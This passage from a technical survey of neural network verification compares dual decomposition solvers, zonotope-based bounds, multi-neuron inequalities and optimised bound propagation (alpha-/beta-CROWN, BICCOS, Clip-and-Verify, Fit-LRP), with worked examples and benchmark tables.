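The proximal solver and the Big-M solver got bounds close to Gurobi's for the triangle relaxation in about a tenth of the time. For the same running time, Big-M gave better average bounds than the proximal solver, even though Big-M has three multipliers per neuron instead of one. Active Set with 600 iterations beat the bounds Gurobi got with the added inequalities, in about a twentieth of the time, and its bounds kept improving up to 1,650 iterations. Saddle Point was rarely worth using for short runs, but it came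 close to Active Set in longer ones. Starting Saddle Point from a few Active Set iterations gave better average bounds than Active Set alone in the same time.

On four CPU cores, Active Set gave better bounds than Gurobi with the added inequalities, and in less time, so the GPU does not explain all of Active Set's advantage. Saddle Point was roughly level with Gurobi on the same cores.

The size of the improvement depended on the network. The gap to Gurobi was smaller on a network trained on adversarial examples. On an MNIST network trained to be easy to verify, Active Set needed 2,500 iterations instead of 600 for the same relative improvement, and the added inequalities tightened Gurobi's bounds less than on the CIFAR-10 network.

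### Fewer nodes in branch and bound

A tighter bound takes longer to compute, and many nodes don't need one. De Palma and colleagues therefore used both a Big-M solver and Active Set in the search. At the root, they measured the improvement g of Active Set's bound over the Big-M bound, and they kept a running average i of how much one split improves the bound. If every split improves the bound by i, a node with bound −B needs B/i more levels of splits, which makes about 2^(B/i + 1) nodes. Starting from a bound that is better by g shrinks this subtree by a factor of about 2^(g/i). The search switches to Active Set for a subtree when this factor is greater than the ratio of Active Set's running time to the Big-M solver's. If Active Set takes eight times as long, it has to improve the bound by as much as three average splits. BaDNB's rule for adding iterations would require eight, because it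 doesn't account for the exponential growth of the tree.

The experiments used BaBSR on the OVAL dataset's 100 properties per network, with a one-hour limit. The table gives the average time, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

| Bounds at each node | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal solver | 884 s (22%) | 568 s (13%) | 281 s (5%) |
| Big-M | 827 s (19%) | 534 s (12%) | 253 s (4%) |
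| Active Set, 100 iterations | 422 s (7%) | 170 s (3%) | 227 s (2%) |
| Big-M + Active Set, 100 iterations | 415 s (7%) | 163 s (3%) | 200 s (2%) |
| Big-M + Active Set, 600 iterations | 360 s (6%) | 181 s (3%) | 148 s (1%) |
| Big-M + Active Set, 1,650 iterations | 463 s (6%) | 286 s (3%) | 251 s (1%) |
| Big-M + Saddle Point, 1,000 iterations | 382 s (7%) | 417 s (7%) | 541 s (7%) |
| Big-M + Saddle Point, 4,000 iterations | 435 s (7%) | 403 s (3%) | 483 s (4%) |
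| Gurobi, triangle, then one added inequality per neuron | 949 s (15%) | 762 s (6%) | 800 s (2%) |
| Gurobi's integer solver with added inequalities | 3,228 s (82%) | 2,501 s (64%) | 3,339 s (91%) |

On Wide, Active Set with 100 iterations processed an average of 1,873 nodes per property, compared with 43,752 for the proximal solver, though each node took about seven times as long. Timeouts again inflate the proximal solver's count, but Active Set also timed out on a much smaller share of properties on Base and Wide.

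Tighter bounds stopped helping fairly soon. Increasing the iterations from 100 to 600 improved results on Base and Deep but not on Wide, and 1,650 iterations were slower than 600 on all three networks. Gurobi's bounds were also tight, and its search on Base took only 1,572 nodes per property, but at about 0.6 seconds per node it was slower than the proximal solver.

The benchmark favours tight relaxations to some extent, because Lu and Kumar tuned it to a Gurobi-based search. Better branching also helped about as much as the tighter relaxation. On the same properties, BaDNB, which keeps the triangle relaxation, was somewhat faster than the best Active Set run on Base, about as fast on Wide and more than ten times faster on Deep. This comparison is rough because the proximal solver's times differ between the two papers. A verifier could combine better branching with a tighter relaxation.

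### Pieces over zonotopes

The relaxation of Anderson and colleagues takes account of how a neuron depends on its inputs, but it still treats the neurons of a layer one at a time. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022), in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, kept the decomposition dual and its multipliers ρ but changed the set over which each piece is minimised. Their solver, ZonoDual, still minimises ρ_kᵀx̂_k − c_kᵀrelu(x̂_k) in each activation piece, but it replaces the box l_k ≤ x̂_k ≤ u_k with a zonotope, which is the image of a box under a linear map and a shift:

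{h + Gy : every entry of y is between −1 and 1}.

The columns of G are the generators. The minimum of a linear function gᵀx̂ over this set is gᵀh − ‖Gᵀg‖₁, so linear minimization still has a closed-form solution.

In the example, the pair of ReLU inputs (2x + 2y, 3x + y) ranges over a parallelogram with corners (4, 4), (0, 2), (−4, −4) and (0, −2). With ρ_1 = 0, the activation piece minimises relu(x̂_1) − relu(x̂_2). Over the parallelogram the minimum is −2, at (0, 2), and the bound is exact before any optimisation. Over the box [−4, 4] × [−4, 4], the minimum is −4, at (−4, 4), which lies outside the parallelogram.

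Deeper layers need a zonotope that contains every possible x̂_k, which a method called DeepZ constructs layer by layer. Linear layers map zonotopes to zonotopes exactly. For an ambiguous ReLU, the output lies between the line with slope u/(u − l) through the origin and a parallel line −ul/(u − l) higher. DeepZ scales the neuron's row of the zonotope by this slope, moves its centre up by half the distance between the lines, and adds a generator of that same length. Jordan and colleagues printed the formula without the move of the centre. With l = −1 and u = 1, their version would allow at most 0.75 for an input of 1, where the ReLU's output is 1.

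If other methods have found tighter intervals for some neurons, the construction can use them to set the slopes. The resulting zonotope is strictly smaller than DeepZ's.

### Bounding a two-layer piece

Jordan and colleagues proved that minimising a piece over a zonotope is equivalent to verifying a two-layer network with y as its input. The minimisation is therefore NP-hard, so the solver needs a lower bound on the minimum.

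ZonoDual divides the neurons of the layer into groups and minimises each group's part of the objective separately. The sum of these minima is at most the true minimum, because different groups may use different values of y. With one neuron per group, the method reduces to the box and the original decomposition dual. A single group with all the neurons gives the exact minimum. Merging groups never loosens the bound.

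Groups of two take little compute to solve exactly. The zonotope of two neurons is a polygon with at most 2m corners, where m is the number of generators. The objective is linear in each quadrant, so its minimum lies at a corner of the polygon, at a point where the boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin. The solver finds the corners by sorting the generators by slope and adding them one after another, which takes time proportional to m log m. It does this only once, and each later evaluation takes time proportional to m. Intersecting the polygon with a rectangle from the intermediate bounds leaves at most 2m + 9 candidate points.

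The choice of pairs also matters, since pairing two neurons helps little when their polygon is nearly a rectangle. For fully connected layers, ZonoDual pairs neurons whose rows of G have large entries in the same columns. For convolutional layers, it pairs neighbours in the image, or neurons at the same position in different channels.

The complete algorithm has three phases:

1. Construct the zonotopes and start from the multipliers of Wong and Kolter's method.
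2. Run 1,000 Adam steps on the multipliers with groups of two, on a GPU.
3. Merge the groups of the last hidden layer into groups of 20, and evaluate the dual once with an integer-programming solver.

The integer programs in the last phase are small, and the solver can stop them early if it uses their lower bounds. Using integer programs during the ascent was much less efficient than using them in the last phase. On an MNIST network with 960 ReLUs, 50 ascent steps with medium-sized groups took about 154 seconds and raised the average bound from −11.73 to −10.95. One evaluation with larger groups then took 8 seconds and raised it to −5.63. Jordan and colleagues also tried approximate minimisation during the ascent, including Frank–Wolfe steps, but the resulting directions were not good enough to improve the final bound.

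### When zonotopes are faster than the LP

The next table compares the methods when they optimise only the bound on the network's output. Each cell gives the average improvement over the LP bound of the triangle relaxation and the average time. "Gurobi, one inequality" adds one of Anderson and colleagues' inequalities per neuron.

| Method | MNIST, 960 ReLUs | MNIST Deep, 5,196 | MNIST Wide, 4,804 | CIFAR-10, 6,244 |
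|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 0, 6.2 s | 0, 4.8 s | 0, 5.5 s | 0, 6.2 s |
| Proximal solver | −0.6, 1.7 s | −2.0, 2.5 s | −0.5, 1.5 s | −0.3, 1.5 s |
| Active Set | +1.6, 10.7 s | +0.3, 16.9 s | +1.1, 10.4 s | +0.7, 10.2 s |
| Gurobi, one inequality | +1.5, 13.1 s | +0.7, 52.4 s | +1.1, 52.4 s | +0.5, 21.3 s |
| ZonoDual, groups of two | +2.8, 5.7 s | +6.6, 10.9 s | +3.7, 10.2 s | +1.2, 7.6 s |
| ZonoDual with integer programs | +6.5, 6.0 s | +24.7, 23.1 s | +12.7, 14.7 s | +6.1, 11.0 s |

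ZonoDual's bounds are the tightest on all four networks, even without the integer programs. The abstract also claims an improvement over linear programming in running time, but the LP is faster on three of these four networks.

The claim does hold when the verifier also optimises the bounds of every hidden neuron. On MNIST Deep, the LPs took 2,132 seconds per image. ZonoDual took 52 seconds when the proximal solver supplied the intermediate bounds, and its final bound was better by 8.2 on average. On MNIST Wide, ZonoDual took 36 seconds and the LPs took 387. The gap was smaller on the smallest network, where ZonoDual took 52 seconds and the LPs took 90.

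Jordan and colleagues also measured how many MNIST images each method could prove robust against all nine wrong classes without branching. On a small convolutional network, ZonoDual proved 52.6% in 38 seconds per image, the proximal solver 16.6% in 6 seconds, and PRIMA, which adds inequalities over several neurons, 59.8% in 42 seconds. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons, ZonoDual proved 28.5%, the proximal solver 19.8% and PRIMA 51.0%. A branch-and-bound verifier based on bound propagation proved more than any of them on both networks, so a tighter bound at the root did not make up for the lack of branching.

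ZonoDual does not include a search, though it could serve as the bounding step in one. Its speed would then depend on the number of generators, which grows by one for every ambiguous ReLU in the earlier layers. The method relies on the ReLU's two linear pieces, so it does not extend to sigmoids.

### A first-order semidefinite solver

Semidefinite relaxations also describe interactions within a layer. The ReLU equation x = relu(x̂) is equivalent to x ≥ 0, x ≥ x̂ and x(x − x̂) = 0. With multipliers on these conditions, the function to minimise is quadratic in the network's values. If every value is rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, the function equals vᵀMv, where v contains the number 1 and all N values, and the matrix M depends on the multipliers. The squared length of v is at most N + 1, so the minimum is at least N + 1 times the smallest eigenvalue of M, or zero if that eigenvalue is positive.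 General-purpose semidefinite solvers store an (N + 1) × (N + 1) matrix, which is impractical for large networks. *Enabling Certification of Verification-Agnostic Networks via Memory-Efficient Semidefinite Programming* (Dathathri and colleagues, 2020) updates the multipliers with first-order steps instead. Its iterative eigenvalue method needs only products of M with a vector, which reduce to forward and backward passes, so the solver never stores M. Jordan and colleagues considered semidefinite bounds for their two-layer pieces but judged that they did not yet scale far enough.

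### Inequalities over two or three neurons

Another option is to keep the triangles and add a few inequalities that involve several ReLUs. In the example, relu(t) − t/2 equals |t|/2, so

(q − (3x + y)/2) − (p − (2x + 2y)/2) = (|3x + y| − |2x + 2y|)/2.

The right-hand side is at most |x − y|/2, and hence at most 1, while the triangles alone limit the left-hand side only to 2. Lowering that limit to 1 gives p − q ≥ (y − x)/2 − 1 ≥ −2, so this inequality also makes the bound exact.

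Computing such inequalities for every group of neurons takes a long time. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, do it only for two or three neurons per round. They score neurons with a rule adapted from branching and take the highest-scoring ones from a single layer. They use a branching rule because a neuron worth splitting is likely to have a triangle that is too loose. Two neurons give four combinations of signs for each choice of slopes, and three give 20.

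For each combination, the method finds the smallest valid limit, which was 1 in the example. It solves a dual problem with projected gradient steps, adding the inequalities it has already found as constraints. It repeats this for every way of fixing the chosen ReLUs as active or inactive, and keeps the weakest limit. In the example, all four cases give 1. The multipliers only determine these limits. Gurobi computes the final neuron bounds by solving LPs that include the new inequalities.

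Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, a verifier that runs on the CPU, and used it only once, before the search began. They tested it on 344 robustness queries for fully connected MNIST networks with several kinds of activation, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per query.

| Bounds before the search | Solved | Average time on solved queries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly (one-pass bounds) | 202 | 751 s |
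| Inequalities for selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Inequalities for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

Each row's average time covers only the queries its method solved, so the averages are over different queries. The number of solved queries is the better measure, but 65 of the 99 additional queries came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where DeepPoly solved 33 of 100 and the new method 98. The extra work made Marabou slower on easy queries. The comparison also omits the GPU verifiers, some of which add inequalities over several neurons as cutting planes to optimised bound propagation.

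## 2021 to 2026: the competition from optimised bound propagation

In the 2021 experiments of De Palma and colleagues, BaBSR with one-pass, fixed-slope bounds timed out on more than half of the properties of every network. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that a verifier can improve the slopes with gradient steps and get bounds that compete with those of the decomposition solvers. This method is now called alpha-CROWN. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) added multipliers for split neurons, and the verifier that combines the two, alpha-beta-CROWN, became the strongest rival of the explicit dual solvers.

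### Gradient steps on the slopes

The backward pass gives a valid bound whatever lower slopes α it uses between 0 and 1. CROWN picks each slope once, but alpha-CROWN treats the slopes as variables and repeats three steps:

1. Run the backward pass with the current slopes. The result is a linear function of the input that never exceeds the network's output, and its minimum over C is the bound.
2. Compute the gradient of the bound with respect to every slope by automatic differentiation, which takes one more pass.
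3. Move the slopes along the gradient and clip each one to the range from 0 to 1.

An iteration takes about as much work as a supergradient iteration on the decomposition dual. (The formula that Xu and colleagues print for the lower bound minimises over the slopes. It should maximise.)

Alpha-CROWN and the decomposition solvers maximise the same function, q(ρ). A propagated bound equals q(ρ) at ρ_k = μ_k, so varying the slopes in the backward recursion produces a family of multipliers. For a neuron with coefficient c, this family contains every ρ from c to 0 if c is negative, but only ρ = cu/(u − l) if c is positive. These are exactly the values that maximise the neuron's own term, min(ρl, 0, (ρ − c)u), for the given c. Unlike alpha-CROWN, the decomposition solvers can also try multipliers that lower a neuron's own term to raise those of an earlier layer.

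In the two-ReLU example, the family is (s, t) = (−α, ½). CROWN's slope of 1 gives a bound of −4, and the gradient there is −4, so a step of size 1/8 moves α to ½ and the bound to −3, the LP's optimum. From the same point, the supergradient solver had four possible corner directions, two of which made the bound much worse because they moved t. alpha-CROWN keeps t at ½ and does not have to choose among tied corners. This is a plausible reason why it needs fewer iterations, but the example has only one hidden layer. In deeper networks the bound is not concave in the slopes, and gradient steps can stall below the LP's value.

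### Improving the intermediate bounds at the same time

Xu and colleagues found that alpha-CROWN can nevertheless give a tighter bound than the LP. An LP solver takes the intermediate bounds l and u as fixed. alpha-CROWN computes them by bound propagation, so they also depend on slopes, and the gradient can improve them along with the output bound. The relaxation therefore gets tighter during the run. An LP solver can't do this, because the problem stops being linear once l and u are variables.

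For example, suppose a neuron in the second hidden layer has the input h = relu(x) − 0.9x, with x between −1 and 1. (The term −0.9x can come from a neuron that is always active.) CROWN's slope of 1 gives a lower limit of −0.1 on h. The upper limit is 0.9, so the neuron is ambiguous, and its triangle allows an output of 0.09 when h is 0, although the true output is 0. Any solver that uses this triangle will have that error. Lowering the slope α to 0.9 raises the lower limit to 0, so the neuron is always active and the error disappears.

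In one test, Xu and colleagues built an LP from intermediate bounds computed with CROWN-style fixed slopes. Its bound was much tighter than the propagated bound at the start, but the optimised bound soon overtook it and kept improving up to 200 iterations. A second LP, built from the optimised intermediate bounds, was slightly tighter than the optimised bound.

The first LP was therefore a weak baseline. If LPs also supply the tightest possible l and u for every hidden neuron, as in the experiments that took Salman and colleagues 22 CPU-years, alpha-CROWN can't do better. Each of its bounds comes from a relaxation no tighter than the corresponding LP, and looser bounds on a neuron never tighten its triangle relaxation. But alpha-CROWN recovers part of the benefit of those LPs in a small fraction of the time.

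### Multipliers for split neurons

When branch and bound fixes a ReLU as active, alpha-CROWN's backward pass uses x = x̂ but ignores the constraint x̂ ≥ 0. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these bounds is incomplete, even if it splits every ReLU.

The two ReLUs from the earlier example of an empty node show the problem. Let g(x) = relu(x − ½) + relu(−x − ½) + ½ for x between −1 and 1, so g is never below ½. In the node with both ReLUs active, which no input can reach, g becomes −½, so the bound is negative and neither ReLU is left to split.

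Xu and colleagues' verifier relied on alpha-CROWN until 12,000 nodes were unresolved, then solved an LP for each of them. If the LP proved a node or found it infeasible, the verifier tried the parent next, since proving the parent removes its whole subtree.

*Beta-CROWN* removes most of the need for these LPs by giving each split condition its own multiplier β ≥ 0. For an active neuron, the solver subtracts βx̂ from the quantity it minimises. This can only lower the objective at points that satisfy x̂ ≥ 0, so the bound stays valid. For an inactive neuron it adds βx̂ instead. In the notation of the decomposition dual,

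ρ = c + β if the neuron is active, and ρ = −β if it is inactive.

With the same β on both neurons of g, the bound is −½ + β. Any β above ½ proves the node.

The two-ReLU network shows that β matters even when every node contains inputs. At the root, the best slopes give −3. If the verifier splits on the first ReLU, its slope is no longer free:

| Node | s | Bound with β = 0 | Best bound | Best β |
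|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU active | −1 + β | −4 | −3 | ¼ to ¾ |
| First ReLU inactive | −β | −4 | −3 | ¼ to ¾ |

Without β, both children have a looser bound than their parent, and adding it brings both back to −3, the LP's value in each child. *Beta-CROWN* proves that, in general, when the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best α and β together give the optimum of the LP that includes the split conditions.

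The decomposition dual has had this property since 2020, through its free ρ on split neurons. *Beta-CROWN* showed how to achieve the same inside a backward pass, with one extra variable per split.

### The same branching rule with two bounding methods

*Fast and Complete* gives the cleanest comparison between the two approaches because it uses BaBSR's branching rule for both. Xu and colleagues ran the decomposition solver and their own method on the Base, Wide and Deep networks with one CPU, one GPU and a limit of one hour per property. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of nodes and the share of timeouts.

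| Properties | BaBSR with LPs | Decomposition dual | alpha-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 523 s, 585 (0%) | 15.7 s, 1,371 (0%) | 11.9 s, 2,589 (0%) |
| Base, medium | 1,335 s, 1,471 (0%) | 51.9 s, 6,482 (0.4%) | 42.0 s, 9,233 (0%) |
| Base, hard | 2,875 s, 1,843 (35.2%) | 628 s, 91,880 (13.4%) | 634 s, 96,755 (13.0%) |
| Wide | 3,326 s, 455 (50.3%) | 511 s, 45,855 (11.4%) | 375 s, 53,481 (8.5%) |
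| Deep | 2,855 s, 365 (54.0%) | 230 s, 6,721 (4.4%) | 81.6 s, 1,439 (1.6%) |

alpha-CROWN was 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast on most of the groups and no faster on the hard Base properties. The easy group gives the best view of the bounds because neither method timed out there. alpha-CROWN needed nearly twice as many nodes, as one would expect from a method that ignores split conditions, but each node took 4.6 milliseconds instead of 11.4.

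The Deep network is the exception, with a factor of 2.8 and far fewer nodes for alpha-CROWN. Optimised intermediate bounds may help more in networks with more layers, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. Timeouts account for about two thirds of the difference in average time.

Hardware and settings affected running time as much as the choice of method did. The decomposition solver averaged 15.7 seconds on the easy group in these runs, compared with 74 in the 2020 experiments of Bunel and colleagues, while the LP version hardly changed (523 seconds compared with 546). The decomposition solver's speedup of about 4.7 times between the two sets of runs is larger than any ratio between the two approaches in the table.

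Xu and colleagues argue that the decomposition dual is a much more complicated optimisation problem and typically needs hundreds of iterations per node. They also tested each component separately and found that optimising the slopes was crucial to the result.

*Beta-CROWN* makes a broader comparison on the OVAL dataset, with verifiers including BaDNB, BaBSR with the decomposition solver, and the Active Set solver. It reports shorter running times and lower timeout rates than earlier complete verifiers. But the figures for the other verifiers come from their own publications, and the machines, branching rules and implementations differ. The comparison is good evidence that the complete system was faster, but weak evidence about the bound alone. In the ablations of De Palma and colleagues, better branching alone had sped up BaBSR on the Deep network more than switching from the decomposition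 dual to alpha-CROWN did on any of the three networks.

### Cutting planes and better search

Bound propagation can also use relaxations tighter than the triangle relaxation. GCP-CROWN extended the backward pass to include multipliers on arbitrary linear inequalities, or cutting planes, much as the Active Set solver puts multipliers on the inequalities of Anderson and colleagues.

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) takes these inequalities from the search itself, in a method called BICCOS. Suppose the verifier has discarded a node in which neurons 1, 2 and 3 are all active. No counterexample can have all three active, so the rest of the search may assume

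a_1 + a_2 + a_3 ≤ 2,

where each a is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. An inequality over fewer neurons excludes more. BICCOS therefore scores how much each neuron on the path influenced the result, which lets it strengthen the inequality. It also searches several trees to find more of them. The method generates hundreds of useful inequalities and works on large networks that earlier cutting-plane methods could not handle.

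Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) change the order of the search and leave the bounds alone. Their method, presented in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, starts with the nodes most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by their depth and bound. On 690 problems, they report speedups of up to 80 times on CIFAR-10 and 25 times on MNIST, mostly on false properties. They describe the classic search as first come, first served, but BaDNB already picked the nodes with the lowest bounds in 2021, so a comparison with it would probably show a smaller gain.

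### The annual competition

alpha-beta-CROWN has won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2025. Its developers credit *Beta-CROWN* for the method behind the 2021 entry. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, which extends branching from ReLUs to functions such as the sigmoid and to products of two variables, names the verifier as the winner in 2023 and 2024. For 2025 there is an account from outside the team, by Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Fit-LRP*.

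Competition rankings compare whole tools. By 2025 alpha-beta-CROWN combined optimised slopes and split multipliers with cutting planes, several branching methods and a component called Clip-and-Verify. We therefore can't tell from the ranking how BaDNB would do with the same additions, or how much of alpha-beta-CROWN's lead comes from replacing free multipliers with slopes.

Descriptions of current verifiers show that optimised bound propagation is the form of the dual that prevailed in practice. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes a search that optimises α and β together for thousands of nodes, using batched matrix multiplications on a GPU. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) gives a batch size of tens of thousands of boxes for problems where the verifier splits the input region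 rather than the ReLUs. Batches of this size let the verifier discard large regions quickly, and coarse bounds are enough for the small ones.

### Activations other than the ReLU

Slopes were harder to optimise for other activations, because a line with a new slope has to be shifted until it is valid again. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, choose a slope m and compute the smallest valid offset for an upper line:

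b(m) = max over x̂ in [l, u] of σ(x̂) − mx̂.

A lower line uses the minimum instead. The sigmoid has a closed formula for the offset. For functions without one, the method first encloses the activation between two piecewise linear functions, then reuses them for every new slope.

Dvijotham and colleagues solved the same problem in 2018. Minimising μx̂ − λσ(x̂) for a positive λ gives −λ·b(μ/λ), so choosing the slope m is the same as choosing μ = mλ. Optimised bound propagation takes λ from the backward pass and optimises only the ratio μ/λ, which avoids the poor pairs of multipliers that slowed the 2018 solver.

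Kern and colleagues verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as the best existing methods. For the activations that their tool and alpha-CROWN both support, their relaxations took 154 lines of code and alpha-CROWN's took 1,340. They also point out that modern verifiers don't need standard LP solvers. With one lower and one upper line per neuron, backward substitution gives the same bound as an LP solver under mild conditions, and is much faster.

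### Multipliers on the input region

LPs and explicit multipliers have a new use in the last step of bound propagation. The backward pass ends with a linear function of the input, which the verifier minimises over a box. If the true input region is smaller than the box, the bound can be looser than necessary.

Clip-and-Verify, which Yarbrough and colleagues describe as part of alpha-beta-CROWN, uses linear constraints to recover some of the loss. For a single constraint gᵀx + h ≤ 0 and a propagated function aᵀx + r, weak duality gives the bound

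min over x in the box of (a + ζg)ᵀx + r + ζh, for any ζ ≥ 0.

As ζ grows, the slope of this value changes only where a coefficient a_j + ζg_j changes sign. If some point in the box satisfies the constraint, the best ζ is zero or one of these breakpoints, so a solver can find it exactly.

For the active child in the table above, the backward pass gives ½x + (3/2)y − 2, which has a minimum of −4 over the square. The split condition is −2x − 2y ≤ 0. Adding it with multiplier ζ gives the bound −|½ − 2ζ| − |3/2 − 2ζ| − 2, which reaches its maximum of −3 for any ζ from ¼ to ¾. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, ζ is the same multiplier as β.

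Clip-and-Verify handles multiple constraints one at a time, which is faster than optimising all the multipliers together but gives looser bounds. Its main use is to tighten the intermediate bounds. Yarbrough and colleagues report that it removed up to 96% of the nodes in its developers' experiments.

Fit-LRP handles the constraints exactly with an LP solver on the CPU. It is meant for control problems, where the input is the state of a physical system and the input region is often a union of polytopes (shapes with flat faces) rather than a box. At each node, it solves one LP per polytope for the final linear function and keeps the worst result. If every LP is infeasible, it discards the node.

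In one benchmark, a spacecraft approaches a dock and a verifier must prove that a function stays negative, which keeps the velocity within its limit. The region is an octagon in position and another in velocity, excluding a cube around the dock. For one diagonal face, maximising the propagated function over the enclosing box gave +23.1, at a corner outside the region. The LPs gave −0.82, which was enough for a proof without branching.

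Yarbrough and colleagues report 47 times fewer branches on the hardest region and a worst-case time 15 times shorter. With the state space partitioned into regions, Fit-LRP on one 64-core server CPU was 6.1 times as fast as alpha-beta-CROWN on a GPU. The tests covered a few control systems, and the paper is still under review.

Fit-LRP's LPs have only the input's coordinates as variables (four in the spacecraft benchmark), because the backward pass has already eliminated the hidden neurons. The result is therefore not a return to the LPs that the decomposition solvers replaced, which had variables for every neuron in the network. An exact solver is fast on Fit-LRP's small LPs, and a tight bound is worth computing when the alternative is to cut a slanted region into many small boxes.

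### Weak duality beyond verification

GEAR, the global optimiser of Zhou and colleagues, applies the same last step to many constraints at once, with a multiplier on each. Each evaluation takes time proportional to the number of constraints times the number of variables and needs no further backward pass. With the best multipliers, the bound equals the optimum of the LP made from the current linear bounds, so closing any remaining gap to the true minimum requires splitting the box.

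The multipliers can also prove that a box contains no feasible point. In the empty node of g, for instance, adding the conditions ½ − x ≤ 0 and ½ + x ≤ 0 gives the contradiction 1 ≤ 0, so a multiplier of 1 on each proves that the node is empty. GEAR tests single constraints on the GPU for every box. For the boxes with the lowest bounds, it also solves an LP on the CPU to find a promising combination, then checks that combination on the GPU.

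Like the proximal solver, GEAR minimises an augmented Lagrangian, but it does so to search for feasible points with a low objective. The search starts from the point and multipliers of GEAR's best dual bound and runs on thousands of boxes in parallel.

GEAR solved sixteen problems that all six solvers in the comparison, including the commercial programs Gurobi and BARON, failed to solve. All sixteen contain exponentials, logarithms or trigonometric functions, which are hard for LP-based solvers to relax tightly.
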